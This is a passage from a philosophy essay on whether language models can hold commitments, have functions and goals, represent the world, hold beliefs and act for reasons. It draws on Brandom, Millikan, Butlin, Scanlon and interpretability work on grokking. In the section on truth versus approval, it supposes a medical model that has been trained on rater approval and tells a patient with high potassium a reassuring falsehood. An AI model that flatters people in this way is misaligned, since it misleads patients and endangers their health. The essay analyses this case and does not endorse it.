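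A further argument in the models' favour starts from Brandom's distinction between sentience, the awareness that people share with animals, and sapience, the ability to use concepts. Many philosophers think that sapience requires sentience. Sambrotta cites Ryan Simonelli's *Sapience without sentience* (2026) for the proposal that it does not. Brandom's own theory gives this proposal some support. He often uses the example of a parrot that has learned to squawk "red" at red things. The parrot sees the colour, but it does not grasp that whatever is red is coloured and isn't green. A language model trained only on text has never seen red, but it can easily draw these inferences. If the ability to draw them is what the parrot lacks, the model has it.

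Sambrotta answers that models lack more than sentience, because they cannot hold commitments or entitlements. So people who accept Brandom's theory can still disagree about whether drawing the right inferences when challenged is enough for a system to have a commitment, or whether something more has to bind it to what it has said.

### One answer, challenged twice

Muhammad tried to find out by challenging Claude Sonnet, a model made by Anthropic. In November 2025, he asked it whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. It replied that adults should generally be free to choose, and that such companions can provide "genuine comfort" but also carry risks such as dependency. It said a ban would be disproportionate and regulation would be better.

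Muhammad first asked the model to reconsider, using more loaded terms, including "manipulative targeting" and "commodification of intimacy". The model said these concerns strengthened the case for regulation but did not change its view of bans, since governments regulate social media and dating apps without banning them. Muhammad objects that the model never revised its appeal to free choice, which is weaker if companies manipulate lonely people.

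Muhammad then told the model to suppose that long-term studies had found that AI companions increase social withdrawal and worsen mental health. It replied that this would contradict the benefits it had described, and that a ban would become "more defensible". But it used only conditional phrases, such as "if the data showed", and never stated outright that its earlier claim was false. He concludes that the model described how a rational speaker would revise her position without clearly revising its own.

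The second result depends on a debatable reading. A thing can comfort people and still harm them in the long run, as alcohol does, so the imagined studies did not require the model to take back "genuine comfort". Since the model had accepted that there was a contradiction, it should have either withdrawn the claim or explained how both could be true. But the model may have said "if" only because the studies were imaginary.

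Even on Muhammad's reading, this is one conversation about one policy question, and he alone decided what would count as owning a withdrawal. The same model might have answered differently a second time, because these systems usually generate text partly at random. He did not put the same challenges to people for comparison. The medical model plainly withdraws its recommendation, and experiments on belief revision can measure how often models do this across many cases.

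Muhammad concedes that many people would hedge in the same way. He replies that a person belongs to a practice in which others can later remind her of what she said and make her correct it, whereas nothing holds Claude to its earlier answers. If that is the important difference, the two challenges do little to support his conclusion, because a model that had said "I was wrong" both times would be no more bound by its answers the next day.

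Brandom compares scorekeeping to the common law, in which judges treat earlier decisions as binding. Other judges made most of those decisions, and a new judge learns about them from written records. A hospital could similarly keep all the advice its model gives a patient, and require the model at each consultation to stand by that advice or give a reason for withdrawing it. The patient could then hold the model to what it had told her months before, even though it had no memory of saying it.

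## The view that selection and training are enough

Some philosophers think that a thinker's standards come from the same kind of source as a heart's. Earlier hearts pumped blood, which kept animals alive long enough to reproduce, and this is why animals have hearts today. Pumping is therefore what hearts are for, and a heart that cannot pump is defective. Such hearts were defective before anyone knew what hearts were for, even though a heart has no commitments and answers to nobody. Hearts also thump, but the noise never helped animals survive, so a silent heart that pumped well would not be defective. On this view, a standard requires a history but not a subject who cares whether anything meets it.

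### Standards from history

In *Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, Millikan (1990) defines a thing's proper functions as the effects that explain why its kind has continued to proliferate. A thing may rarely perform its function. Very few sperm reach an ovum, but the function of their tails is to get them there, because only the sperm that got there left descendants. A thing may even be unable to perform its function, as when a male hoverfly is blind and cannot chase females.

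A healthy male hovers in one spot and darts after any female that passes. He does not fly straight at her but turns so as to intercept her. The biologists Collett and Land worked out the rule that his turns obey:

$$\text{turn} = \theta - \frac{\omega}{10} \pm 180^\circ$$

Here $\theta$ is how far her image is from the centre of his retina, in degrees, and $\omega$ is how fast it is moving, in degrees per second. If the image is 60 degrees off centre and moving at 100 degrees per second, he has to turn through 180 − (60 − 10) = 130 degrees. The fly presumably does not represent this formula, but he has a mechanism that evolution retained because males who turned in this way caught females.

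The mechanism that sends a male hoverfly after females also sends him after pebbles and distant birds. He reliably chases anything that looks the right size, but Millikan denies that this is his biological purpose, because chasing birds never helped an ancestor to reproduce. When he chases a bird, he makes the correct turn but doesn't achieve its purpose, which is to reach a female.

Millikan extends the account to learning. A rat that falls ill after eating something will avoid that taste from then on. If it eats soap and falls ill, it acquires the purpose of avoiding soap, even if no rat has had that purpose before. The purpose can be useless, if an infection caused the illness, or harmful, if the rat learns to avoid corn and there is nothing else to eat. Millikan still counts these purposes as biological, because evolution produced the mechanism through which the rat acquired them.

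Fred Dretske gave learning a larger role. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, explains Dretske's theory with a bird that learns to eat red pellets. A state of the bird's visual system occurs when red pellets are in view, and the bird learns to peck when it is in that state, partly because pecking then brings food. Dretske held that the state thereby comes to represent red pellets, and that the bird acts because of what the state represents. A thermostat also has an internal state that occurs when it is cold and turns on the heating, but it did not learn the connection. According to Butlin, Dretske thought that genuine artificial intelligence was impossible because nothing artificial could be a product of learning. Neural networks now learn most of what they do, so that argument no longer excludes them.

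Not everything that persists because of its effects has a function. A leak in a gas hose may persist because the gas poisons everyone who comes to mend it, but poisoning people is not the leak's function. In *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), Nicholas Shea addresses this problem by specifying which processes create functions, and he includes learning from feedback as well as natural selection. According to Butlin, Shea includes both because they produce complex systems that can reliably bring about an outcome in varied circumstances, often by using representations. Including learning from feedback matters for trained networks, which learn this way but did not evolve.

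### Addition in a small network

Millikan also uses functions to answer Kripke's question about addition. If someone's past answers fit both addition and "quaddition", what makes it true that she means addition, and so ought to answer 68 + 57 with 125 and not 5? Instructions she gave herself don't settle this, because they can be interpreted in more than one way, and further instructions on how to interpret them have the same problem. Her dispositions don't settle it either, because people are disposed to make mistakes, and some numbers are too big for anyone to add. Including her disposition to correct herself does not help, because people sometimes "correct" a right answer to a wrong one. Kripke took Wittgenstein to conclude that no fact about her settles what she means.

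Researchers have largely worked out a small neural network's method of addition from its internals, though nobody can yet do this with a person's brain. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied networks that learn modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. On a clock with 113 hours, numbered from 0 to 112, 68 + 57 wraps around to 12. The full addition table has 113 × 113 = 12,769 entries. The networks learned from part of the table and at first did well only on that part. Much later in training, they began to get the rest right too, a delayed improvement known as grokking.

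Nanda and colleagues found that the trained network turns addition into rotation. It places each number at an angle on a circle, combines the two angles, and gives a high score to the answer at the resulting position. In simplified form, the score for a possible answer $c$ is

$$\text{score}(c)=\sum_{k}\cos\left(\frac{2\pi k}{113}\,(a+b-c)\right)$$

where $k$ is the number of times the numbers from 0 to 112 wind round the circle. If they wind round once, each step is about 3.19 degrees. The number 68 is at 216.6 degrees and 57 is at 181.6, which add up to 398.2. Taking away a full turn leaves 38.2 degrees, the position of 12.

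With one winding, 11 and 13 score about 0.998, almost as high as 12, which scores 1. With 40 windings, they score about −0.61, while 12 still scores 1. Combining several windings therefore separates the right answer from the others more clearly. Nanda and colleagues confirmed the algorithm by removing parts of these wave patterns and measuring the effect. They also found that grokking was less sudden than it looked. The network first memorised answers, then gradually built the rotation mechanism while the memorised answers still interfered, and finally lost the memorised part.

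*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extends the analysis to other mathematical operations. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) explains how training produces the wave patterns from random starting values in a simpler network. Other researchers found qualitatively different mechanisms when they changed the training settings. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes these findings and proposes an abstract algorithm that the mechanisms share.

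Suppose 68 + 57 was not in the part of the table used for training. The network's training answers then fit both modular addition and a deviant rule that gives the same answers for the training pairs and 5 for all others. The internal algorithm determines which rule describes what the network will do. It treats every pair in the same way, so the network will answer 12.

But this does not settle whether 12 is the *right* answer. If a hardware fault changed some of the weights and the network answered 5, a full description of the damaged network would explain the 5 just as well as the earlier description explained the 12. Neither description would show which answer was a mistake. The rotation also does not show that the network ought to be doing clock arithmetic rather than ordinary addition, in which the right answer would be 125.

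Philosophers have proposed several ways of filling this gap, including Hannah Ginsborg's appeal to a learner's own sense of how to go on. Millikan appeals to function. Suppose no male hoverfly has ever met a female whose image moved clockwise at between 500 and 510 degrees per second. The successes of past males then also fit a "quoverfly" rule, which is to turn as usual except at those speeds, when the male should do nothing. Millikan replies that the exception played no part in explaining why those males caught females, just as the colour of a red, fur-lined coat plays no part in explaining why it keeps her warm. Similarly, training kept the network's weights because they gave the modular sum for the pairs that came up. An exception for other pairs plays no part in explaining why the weights were kept, so the damaged network's 5 is an error.

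This is a good answer to the claim that no fact could separate a rule from its deviant versions. But Millikan assumes that the quoverfly rule really is the ordinary rule with something added, and not just more complicated in our vocabulary. She admits that this depends on a distinction between natural and artificial properties, which she does not defend. A sceptic may say that this distinction was what needed explaining.

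The network raises another difficulty. Its score measured only the training pairs, and the memorised answers improved that score too. The view therefore has to explain why the rotation mechanism was selected for adding, and not just for reproducing those pairs. The best reply is that the mechanism got each pair right by the same operation, which works because it adds, whereas the memorised answers worked one pair at a time. If that is right, the training history alone does not determine the function, and one also needs to know how the network's parts produced their good scores.

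### Functions and goals

A system can have functions without having goals. A heart, for example, has the function of pumping blood but does not pursue anything. Butlin uses the difference between supervised learning and reinforcement learning to explain what kind of history gives a whole system a goal.

Butlin's example of supervised learning is AlexNet, a 2012 network that learned from labelled pictures to sort images into 1,000 categories. AlexNet meets Dretske's conditions, since it learns to output "panda" partly because some internal pattern correlates with pictures of pandas. Butlin thinks this shows that Dretske's conditions are too weak, because AlexNet does not seem to be pursuing anything. Its label for one picture has no effect on which picture comes next, so it cannot learn to produce a label for the sake of what follows.

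Butlin contrasts it with DQN, a 2015 system that learned to play Atari games. DQN observes the screen and the change in the score, but nobody tells it which move was correct. It estimates the total future score that each move will lead to, and adjusts the estimate by an error:

$$\delta = R+\gamma\,Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)$$

$R$ is the immediate reward, and $Q(s,a)$ is the current estimate for making move $a$ in situation $s$. $Q(s',a')$ is the estimate for the best move in the situation that follows, and $\gamma$ reduces the weight of later rewards. Suppose a move with a current estimate of 4 earns no points but leads to a situation where the best move is estimated at 10, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. The error is 0 + (0.9 × 10) − 4 = 5, so the move's estimate goes up. Over many games, credit for a high score passes back to the moves that made it possible. DQN can therefore learn to make a move because of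 what it leads to, and Butlin concludes that DQN has a goal and is an agent.

On his account, DQN is still an agent after engineers stop its training, because its moves still result from that history. The fixed parameters of the medical model therefore do not count against it. But if engineers used supervised learning to train a second network to copy every move DQN made, the copy would not be an agent. This result is awkward because the two would play identically, but it follows from making goals depend on history.

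Butlin denies that a language model trained only to predict text is an agent, since its predictions during training do not change the text it sees next. He mentions that engineers sometimes add reinforcement learning, but does not say whether this would make the model an agent. The medical model could meet his conditions if it were trained on raters' scores for complete answers. Each token it writes becomes part of its input, and a sentence that checks the draft against the laboratory report brings no reward until the advice is finished. If training strengthened such checks because they led to higher-scoring advice, the model learned to check for the sake of the later result.

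But one can also treat the whole answer as a single output. The training is then more like learning which of several slot machines pays best. Butlin says this kind of learning is not enough for agency, because pulling one lever does not change the situation the learner faces next. His account would fit more clearly if the model had learned over whole consultations, where asking the patient a question changes what she says next. Having a goal in this sense does not require the system to have the goal in mind, nor does it settle whether the system acts for reasons.

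### Functions that concern the world

Even if the medical model has functions or goals, they might concern only words. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that training can give a model's internal states functions that concern potassium itself.

On this view, an internal state must carry information about something in the world, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information. The first condition is easier to meet. Doctors measure potassium and write about the results, so patterns in medical text reflect facts about blood, and a network trained on that text can pick up this information without any contact with patients.

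Coelho Mollo and Millière describe a simple case to show how a model could meet the condition about selection. Judges compare pairs of answers and choose the one with more truth and less falsehood, and training makes the chosen answers more likely. The model still works by predicting tokens, but training favours internal states that help it say what is true, and those states acquire the function of tracking the relevant facts. The model may still make many mistakes, because a state can have a function that it fails to perform.

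More tentatively, Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that predicting text can sometimes be enough. Their example is Othello-GPT, a network trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Researchers found that it had developed an internal record of which squares belonged to which player. When they altered one square in this record, the network's predictions of legal moves changed to match. The record helped the network predict moves because it tracked the board, so tracking the board is plausibly its function. Coelho Mollo and Millière concede that this argument may apply only in limited areas, because Othello has fixed rules and most text does not.

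Coelho Mollo and Millière do not claim that models understand language or have any idea of truth. In a later post about the paper, they suggest that a model's internal states may represent features that match no human concept. The medical model, for example, might track something that usually goes with high potassium but that no doctor has a word for. It could then be wrong about that feature without representing potassium at all.

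### Truth or approval

The judges in the simple case choose answers for their truth, but real raters also like answers that sound confident or kind. Suppose the medical model's training included 100 comparisons between advice that took account of a laboratory result and advice that ignored it. Raters chose the accurate advice 90 times. The other ten times, the advice that ignored the result sounded more confident, and they chose it for that reason. Approval explains all 100 choices, while truth can explain at most 90. By Millikan's reasoning about the coat, winning approval might therefore seem to be the model's function, in which case a pleasing falsehood would be a success.

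This is too quick, because something can have several functions, each a means to the next. A heart pumps blood, which supplies oxygen, which helps the animal live long enough to reproduce. A heart that pumps badly is defective even if the animal has many offspring. Similarly, an internal state of the model may vary with the patient's potassium level. If training kept this state because advice based on the actual result usually won approval, its function is to carry information about potassium, as a means to approval.

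Suppose the model now tells a patient with dangerously high potassium that the drug is safe. This could have happened in two ways:

- The state that tracks potassium failed to register the result. It misrepresented her blood, so the model made an error about medicine.
- That state registered the result, but another part of the network, which training had kept because raters liked reassurance, prevented it from affecting the advice. The reassuring part did exactly what training had kept it for.

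In the case of reassurance, the advice is still false, and the information about potassium did not perform its function. But this happened because of a conflict between functions, and nothing in the network misrepresented the patient's blood. The failure is more like a doctor telling a patient what she wants to hear than a doctor misreading a chart. Both kinds of failure can produce the same words, so researchers would have to look inside the network to tell them apart.

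Raters who try to choose only true answers can also be wrong, because they have to rely on what they believe. If they all thought that salt substitutes were safe for everyone with high blood pressure, training would favour answers that recommended them even to people with high potassium. In Coelho Mollo and Millière's example, the functions therefore concern the truth only to the extent that the raters' beliefs are true.

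Millikan's rat avoids harmless soap, which is a mistake because evolution retained that kind of learning for avoiding poison. One could reply that the salt-substitute answer is likewise a mistake because the purpose of the training process was to produce accurate advice. But engineers, not evolution, gave the training process that purpose, so the standard by which the answer is mistaken still comes from people.

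*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) treats this as an advantage. It holds that an AI system's function is whatever people design, deploy or use it for, and that a part of the system has the function of contributing to that. People need not know how the part works. Roman concrete resisted seawater because of minerals the Romans knew nothing about, but the tiny plates those minerals formed still served the builders' purpose. If a hospital uses the medical model for accurate advice, a false statement about potassium is an error regardless of what the raters rewarded.

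This gives a clear test for error, and it suits engineers who want to know why a model fails at its present job. But the standard changes with the user. If a television company used the same network to write a hospital drama, the same false sentence would not be an error. The standard applies to the model the way "heat the room" applies to a thermostat, so it is a poor candidate for a norm that comes from the model itself.

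### Whether functions carry an "ought"

In *Norms of Nature* (2001), Paul Sheldon Davies denies that natural functions carry norms. He argues in part that defining traits by what they were selected for makes malfunction impossible. Selection favoured hearts that could pump. If a heart is by definition the kind of thing that selection favoured for pumping, then something that cannot pump is not a heart of that kind, and so cannot be a bad one. Davies thinks selection explains why certain traits are common, and that talk of what they are supposed to do adds only our own expectations.

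Defenders can answer the argument about malfunction by classifying things by descent. A diseased heart is still a heart because it developed through the same inherited process as the hearts of its owner's ancestors, just as a crippled hoverfly is still a hoverfly. The standard is also more than an expectation, since someone can expect a thing to fail and still judge it defective, as the owner of Vaesen's car does.

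Davies has a stronger case about the word "ought". The proteins on the surface of a virus have the function of getting it into our cells. A virus whose proteins fail is defective as a virus, but nobody thinks it has done anything it ought not to. Coelho Mollo and Millière speak only of "descriptive normativity", and Butlin uses "norm" for any standard of success that is not arbitrary. A defender of the view can accept that functions only sort performances into successes and failures. That is enough for a model's internal state to be wrong about potassium, but something else has to explain why anyone should care about being right.

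In *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), Tyler Burge objects that natural selection favours what is useful, which is not the same as what is accurate. The deer that fled at every rustle showed this difference. Even what an animal sees can be useful but inaccurate. A rabbit might do best if it always saw hawks as closer than they are, because it would run sooner.

Millikan replies that a representation usually helps *by* being accurate. The angle of a honeybee's dance gives the direction of nectar, and the bees that follow it benefit because the angle matches the direction. If a wrong dance happened to send them to other flowers, it would be useful only by luck. This reply suits the bee better than the rabbit, whose error is useful because it is an error. Millikan could say that the rabbit really represents the hawk as close enough to run from, which would be accurate. Burge would object that this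 adjusts the account of what the rabbit sees to match what is useful for it.

The objection has less force against some trained systems. When a model calculates a drug dose and a program checks its answer against the correct figure, training rewards accuracy directly. Burge's gap reappears when the score comes from people's approval, because people can approve of an inaccurate answer, much as inaccuracy can help the rabbit survive.

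### Norms of a system and norms for it

Even a standard of accuracy might apply to the model without being a norm *for* the model. In a comment on Coelho Mollo and Millière's post, Wolfgang Stegemann objects that meaning comes from outside these systems, from the people who write the text, set the targets and interpret the outputs. Wojciech Kryszak adds that people also tune an ordinary industrial controller until it behaves successfully, and asks what the difference is. In *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, Cojocariu (2026) agrees with Coelho Mollo and Millière that the vector grounding problem is about how representations connect to things in the world, but considers it unsolved.

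Millikan's reply applies to people as much as to machines. Some norms must guide a person without her thinking of them, because otherwise consulting each rule would require consulting another, without end. Millikan concludes that explicit intentions rest on unexpressed purposes, and that someone who has the purpose of speaking truly thereby sets "a standard for oneself" that she may fail to meet.

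The regress shows that not every step in following a norm can depend on recognition, but it does not show that a norm can bind from within when there is no recognition at all, as with the hoverfly. The physician strikes out the drug because she sees that the potassium result counts against it, whereas the hoverfly never sees anything wrong with chasing a bird.

A defender can answer that selection or training can produce the ability to see a mistake. If training favoured answers in which the medical model corrected its own errors, it may have an internal state whose function is to mark a draft as mistaken. The standard would then operate within the model, not only in an observer's assessment of it. Kryszak's controller also detects errors, but only as differences from a target that it cannot evaluate. The model's state might respond to many kinds of evidence, including the message that blood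 cells burst in the tube.

However, this reply relies on what the model can do now, whereas the theory makes its functions depend on its history. Philosophers test such theories with a "swampman", an exact copy of a living adult that forms by chance in a swamp. A chance copy of the physician would read the report, withdraw the drug and explain why. Yet according to the theory, none of her states would have a function, because she has no history of selection or learning, so she could not even be wrong about the patient's potassium. Butlin similarly accepts that such a copy would not immediately be an agent. Her states might acquire functions as she learned from feedback, but it is hard to believe that until then she would have no grasp of her reason for withdrawing the drug.

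## The view that reasons bind any thinker

Realists about reasons can say that the chance copy of the physician has a reason to withdraw the drug from the moment she forms, because the potassium result counts against it for anyone who has to decide, whatever her history and whatever she wants. In *Being Realistic about Reasons* (2014), T. M. Scanlon describes being a reason as a relation with four parts:

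$$R(p,x,c,a)$$

The relation holds when the fact $p$ is a reason for the agent $x$, in circumstances $c$, to do or believe $a$. The circumstances can include what the agent wants. For example, the fact that a café sells good cake is a reason to go there only for someone who likes cake. But the relation doesn't require the circumstances to include wants, and it is hard to see what wants would add to a reason for belief. If a laboratory report makes it likely that a patient's potassium is high, a bored doctor has as much reason to believe it as a devoted one.

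### Belief and truth

Bernard Williams wrote in "Deciding to Believe" (1973) that beliefs aim at truth, and used the idea to explain why people cannot believe things at will. Suppose someone offers the physician £1,000 to believe that the patient's potassium is normal. She can say that it is, or avoid looking at the report, but she can't form the belief at will. To do that, she would have to form it whether or not it was true. If she knew she had done so, she could not regard the result as a belief about the patient.

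*Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes imagining from believing with the example of someone who imagines being the head chef at a French restaurant. He makes no mistake in imagining this, but if he believes it, his belief is defective simply because it is false, even if it gives him confidence in the kitchen.

Philosophers explain this aim in different ways. J. David Velleman, in "On the Aim of Belief" (2000), observes that a person who imagines, assumes or believes something treats it as true, but only a believer does so in order to get the truth right. She may have this aim consciously, or mental processes may regulate her beliefs without her thinking about it. Ralph Wedgwood's "The Aim of Belief" (2002) treats the aim as a norm, on which a belief is correct if and only if it is true. He uses this norm to explain the norms of rational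 belief, such as following the evidence.

On Velleman's account, a machine could aim at truth because of how it regulates its internal states, even if it never recognised truth as a standard. On Wedgwood's account, the norm of truth applies to anything with beliefs. Neither account requires the believer to have anything at stake. But someone could accept that a false belief is faulty as a belief and still ask why she should mind having one.

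### Evidence about things that don't matter

Instrumentalists answer that true beliefs help people get what they want. On their view, the physician should follow the laboratory report because she wants to help the patient and is more likely to do so if she is right about the potassium. W. V. Quine called the theory of good reasoning "the technology of truth-seeking". If instrumentalists are right, evidence gives reasons only to someone with goals, so having reasons to believe what is true does require having something at stake, at least in the sense of caring about something.

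Thomas Kelly objected in "Epistemic Rationality as Instrumental Rationality" (2003) that people have reasons to believe things about matters they have no interest in. One of his examples is whether Bertrand Russell was left-handed. Suppose a woman who doesn't care about this at all picks up an old newspaper on a train and sees several photographs of Russell writing with his left hand. She would do nothing wrong if she turned the page without forming a view, but she would be making a mistake if she concluded that he was right-handed. The instrumentalist has to explain why this is a mistake even though it doesn't set back any of her goals.

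Nobody seems to want the truth about everything, although an instrumentalist might say that everyone wants true beliefs in general. People actively avoid some truths. For example, someone looking forward to a film does not want to know how it ends. If a friend who has seen it tells her anyway, she has an excellent reason to believe him, even though she wanted to avoid learning the ending.

A better answer is that nobody can tell in advance which truths will be useful, so a habit of following the evidence serves people's goals even when a particular belief does not. This explains why the habit is good, but the photographs would support the conclusion about Russell just as well if the woman on the train had only an hour to live. The conclusion is reasonable because of what the photographs show about his hands, regardless of whether her habit benefits her.

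The instrumentalist can retreat further by distinguishing what the evidence supports from whether anyone has a reason to follow it. On this view, the photographs support the claim for everyone, but give a reason to believe it only to people whose goals would be served by being right. This position is consistent, but it implies that the woman could recognise that all her evidence points to Russell's being left-handed, believe the opposite, and have no reason to change her mind. That is hard to accept, because she can see her mistake as clearly as the man who cared about nothing could see his.

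Her lack of interest explains why she might never have asked the question. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, remarks that he does not normally learn the ratio of people wearing spectacles to people wearing trousers in a room, though he could easily find out. People's interests largely determine which questions they take up, but not which answers the evidence supports. A language model gets its questions from its users, so a lack of interests would not by itself prevent evidence from bearing on its answers.

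Realists might try to explain the authority of evidence by saying that every true belief is valuable in itself. *Kornblith on Epistemic Normativity* tests this with a belief about the size of a dust bunny under the furniture. If someone could gain anything worthwhile by forgetting the size, losing this true belief would seem not to matter. The belief's value could therefore provide only a very weak reason to hold it, but someone who has just measured the dust bunny has a strong reason.

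Berker (2013), in *Epistemic Teleology and the Separateness of Propositions*, also argues against deriving what people ought to believe from the value of states such as having true beliefs. He thinks this leads to implausible trade-offs, as similar theories do in ethics. Suppose a rich donor will fund the physician's research, which would give her a hundred new true beliefs, if she comes to share his belief in a quack remedy. She would believe more truths as a result, but her belief in the remedy would still be irrational. Realists do better to treat evidential support as basic, though this leaves them without a deeper explanation of its authority.

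### Recognising reasons and reacting to them

Reasons that apply to any thinker still do not apply to a stone, so realists must say what a thinker has to be able to do. Many philosophers start from *Responsibility and Control* (1998), in which John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza ask when people are morally responsible for their actions. They distinguish receptivity, the capacity to recognise reasons, from reactivity, the capacity to act on those reasons. To test for these capacities, they hold fixed the process that led to an action and ask what the agent would have done if her reasons had been different.

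An agent is strongly responsive if she would recognise and act on every sufficient reason to do otherwise. Few people would meet this standard, because tired or weak-willed people often ignore reasons they recognise. An agent is weakly responsive if she would recognise and act on a sufficient reason in at least one possible case. This standard is too easy to meet, because a doctor who withheld the drug at a potassium level of 6.5 but saw nothing wrong with it at 7.5 would pass, although she would not seem to understand what was wrong at 6.5. Fischer and Ravizza therefore settle on moderate responsiveness, which requires the agent to recognise reasons in a pattern that makes sense, but to react to a sufficient reason in only one possible case.

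Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, argues that weak responsiveness is enough for both people and machines, and that current language models arguably show some. Companies train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, but these aims often conflict. A model that comments on a user's mediocre novel has to work out how much truth to tell, as a friend would, and no fixed rule settles this. Sekatskaya suggests that if a system can respond to its users' reasons, it may be able to respond to its own. She also denies that it would have to start acting unprompted. Animals that can plan can also act unprompted, but she thinks this connection is an accident of evolution.

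The example of the novel does not establish as much as she needs, because a swindler can track his victim's reasons closely without taking any of them as a reason for himself. Fischer and Ravizza also rejected weak responsiveness as too weak, so a single suitable reaction would not satisfy them. A pattern of such reactions would be better evidence. For example, the medical model should flag a problem with the drug at 7.5 as well as at 6.5, whatever units the laboratory uses.

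Fischer and Ravizza also require that the process behind an action be the agent's own. Suppose a scientist secretly installs a process in a woman's brain that responds perfectly to reasons. They would deny that she is responsible for what it makes her do, because she has never taken responsibility for the process. People take responsibility by seeing themselves as the source of their actions and accepting that others may fairly praise or blame them for what they do. They must base this view of themselves on suitable evidence, such as experience of how their actions affect the world.

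Training can resemble the scientist's intervention, but so can an upbringing, and the requirement concerns how someone later regards habits she did not choose. A model can write that it takes responsibility for its advice, but if it never learns what happened to the patients it advised, that statement does not rest on its experience of giving advice. The requirement may matter less for recognising reasons to believe something than for being open to blame. A small child who looks into an empty biscuit tin can recognise a reason to think the biscuits are gone long before she accepts that anyone may fairly blame her for eating them.

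### Looking ahead before acting

Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, argues that some machines already act for reasons, namely reinforcement learners that use a model of their environment to search through the possible results of their actions. Rusanen, Lappi and colleagues (2021), in *Action control, forward models and expected rewards*, describe this kind of control as choosing the action with the highest expected reward, according to a predictive model of the world.

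Suppose a robot carries blood samples to a hospital laboratory. It earns 10 points for a delivery and loses one for every minute it takes. It can use a ramp or a lift, and its model predicts that the lift will work 80 per cent of the time. Its search goes as follows:

1. It considers the ramp, which takes four minutes, and gives it a value of 10 − 4 = 6.
2. It considers the lift. If the lift works, the delivery takes two minutes and is worth 8.
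3. If the lift is stuck, the robot will have another choice. Waiting would make the journey 12 minutes long, for a value of −2. Turning back to the ramp would make it seven, for a value of 3. The robot keeps the better figure.
4. It weights the two outcomes by their probabilities, so the lift is worth (0.8 × 8) + (0.2 × 3) = 7.
5. It compares 7 with 6 and takes the lift.

Now suppose the lift has an out-of-order notice on it, and the robot's model has learned what such notices predict. The chance of the lift working falls to 10 per cent and the value of going to the lift falls to (0.1 × 8) + (0.9 × 3) = 3.5, so the robot takes the ramp. A robot that only stored the values 7 and 6, without a model to recalculate them, would keep going to the lift until enough failed trips lowered the lift's stored value below 6.

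Butlin, quoted by Dung, says that systems of this kind represent and act on "facts which count in favour of their actions, given their goals". The notice is a reason in this sense, because it bears on how to deliver the samples quickly. But the search takes the points as given, so the robot cannot use it to assess whether the samples should be delivered. The example therefore supports the claim that such systems can respond to the kind of reasons instrumentalists accept, but not yet to reasons that hold whatever one's goals are.

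The robot's predictions depend less on its goals than its choices do. If the engineers rewarded it for staying away from the laboratory, the notice would still mean that the lift was probably broken. This resembles Kelly's point about evidence, but it is not true of every system. MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, learned to predict only rewards, good moves and the values of positions. Its model did not have to represent anything that did not affect these.

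In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung replies that Butlin has described goal-directed control, which falls short of acting for reasons. When a person reaches for a cup, her brain may calculate the results of different movements without her having access to the calculations, and it would be odd to call them her reasons. Butlin could answer that the robot's search is different because it controls what the whole system does. Even so, the robot may have no standpoint from which the result of the search is a reason *for it*.

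Dung holds that a system is not an agent at all unless it pursues goals in at least a minimal sense. But he thinks a yes-or-no verdict gives little information about how agents differ, so he proposes a profile with five dimensions. Applied to a medical model that only writes text, it looks roughly like this:

| Dimension | What increases it | The medical model |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Pursuing certain states despite disturbances, and comparing outcomes before acting | Some |
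| Autonomy | Starting one's own activity and learning from the world | Little, since it waits for a prompt and its parameters are fixed |
| Efficacy | Changing the world without someone else's help | Little, since a person has to act on its advice |
| Planning | Making decisions that depend on one another over a long period | Some within a conversation |
| Intentionality | Having beliefs, and reflecting on one's reasons | Disputed |

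The profile makes it easier to see which improvements are relevant. If the hospital let the model order drugs directly, the model would gain efficacy but would be no better at recognising a reason. Conversely, Dung notes that people with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only with their eyes, lack efficacy but have the other capacities in full.

On the last dimension, Dung proposes that a system acts for reasons if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons *as* reasons, then endorse or revise them. By beliefs he means states that carry information, combine flexibly with one another and with different motives, and change in response to evidence. He leaves open whether a system could act for reasons without meeting these conditions. The robot would probably not meet the reflection condition. The medical model writes sentences that assess its grounds, but it would take experiments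 to find out whether those sentences guide its advice.

### When a model ought to be coherent

Hofweber and colleagues ask whether norms of coherence, such as the norm against contradictory beliefs, apply to language models. They distinguish being irrational from being *arational*. A person who contradicts herself is irrational because she breaks a norm that applies to her, whereas a toaster is arational because no norm of rationality applies to it. For a language model, the answer depends on whether it has beliefs. Carrying information is not enough, since tracks in the snow carry information about the local wildlife even though the snow has no beliefs.

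Hofweber and colleagues grant, for the sake of argument, that a model's internal states represent the world, but they deny that these states are beliefs if the model has only learned to predict ordinary text. By the standard of its training, a state is defective if it leads to the wrong probabilities for the next token. A simple but false picture of the world might predict the text best, and it would then not be defective by this standard. The states would not have to be coherent either, because people contradict one another in the text the model has to match.

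Further training can change this. Hofweber and colleagues argue that if raters reward truthful answers, the model's internal states can acquire truth as part of their standard of correctness and so become beliefs. The norm of consistency then applies, because contradictory beliefs cannot all be true. A camera, or training text that developers chose for its truth, could have the same effect. Hofweber and colleagues concede that raters can reward only what they believe to be true.

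Hofweber and colleagues say that truth is only a means to predicting text, so it is not the standard for the states that do the predicting. This argument may exclude too much, because it seems to apply to human beliefs as well. Natural selection favoured human brains for helping people survive and reproduce, and accurate beliefs were only a means to that. If truth can be the standard for beliefs even when it is only a means, some models may have had beliefs before anyone rewarded them for truthfulness.

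Beliefs also come in degrees, which philosophers call credences. A model's output probabilities are not credences, because they concern which token comes next and not whether a claim is true. Hofweber and colleagues connect the two through what they call the Minimal Assent Connection. They ask the model "Is it the case that $p$?" and add up the probabilities of all the ways of assenting, such as "yes" and "indeed", to get $as(p)$. They do the same for ways of dissenting to get $ds(p)$. The model's credence in $p$ is then

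$$cr(p)=\frac{as(p)}{as(p)+ds(p)}$$

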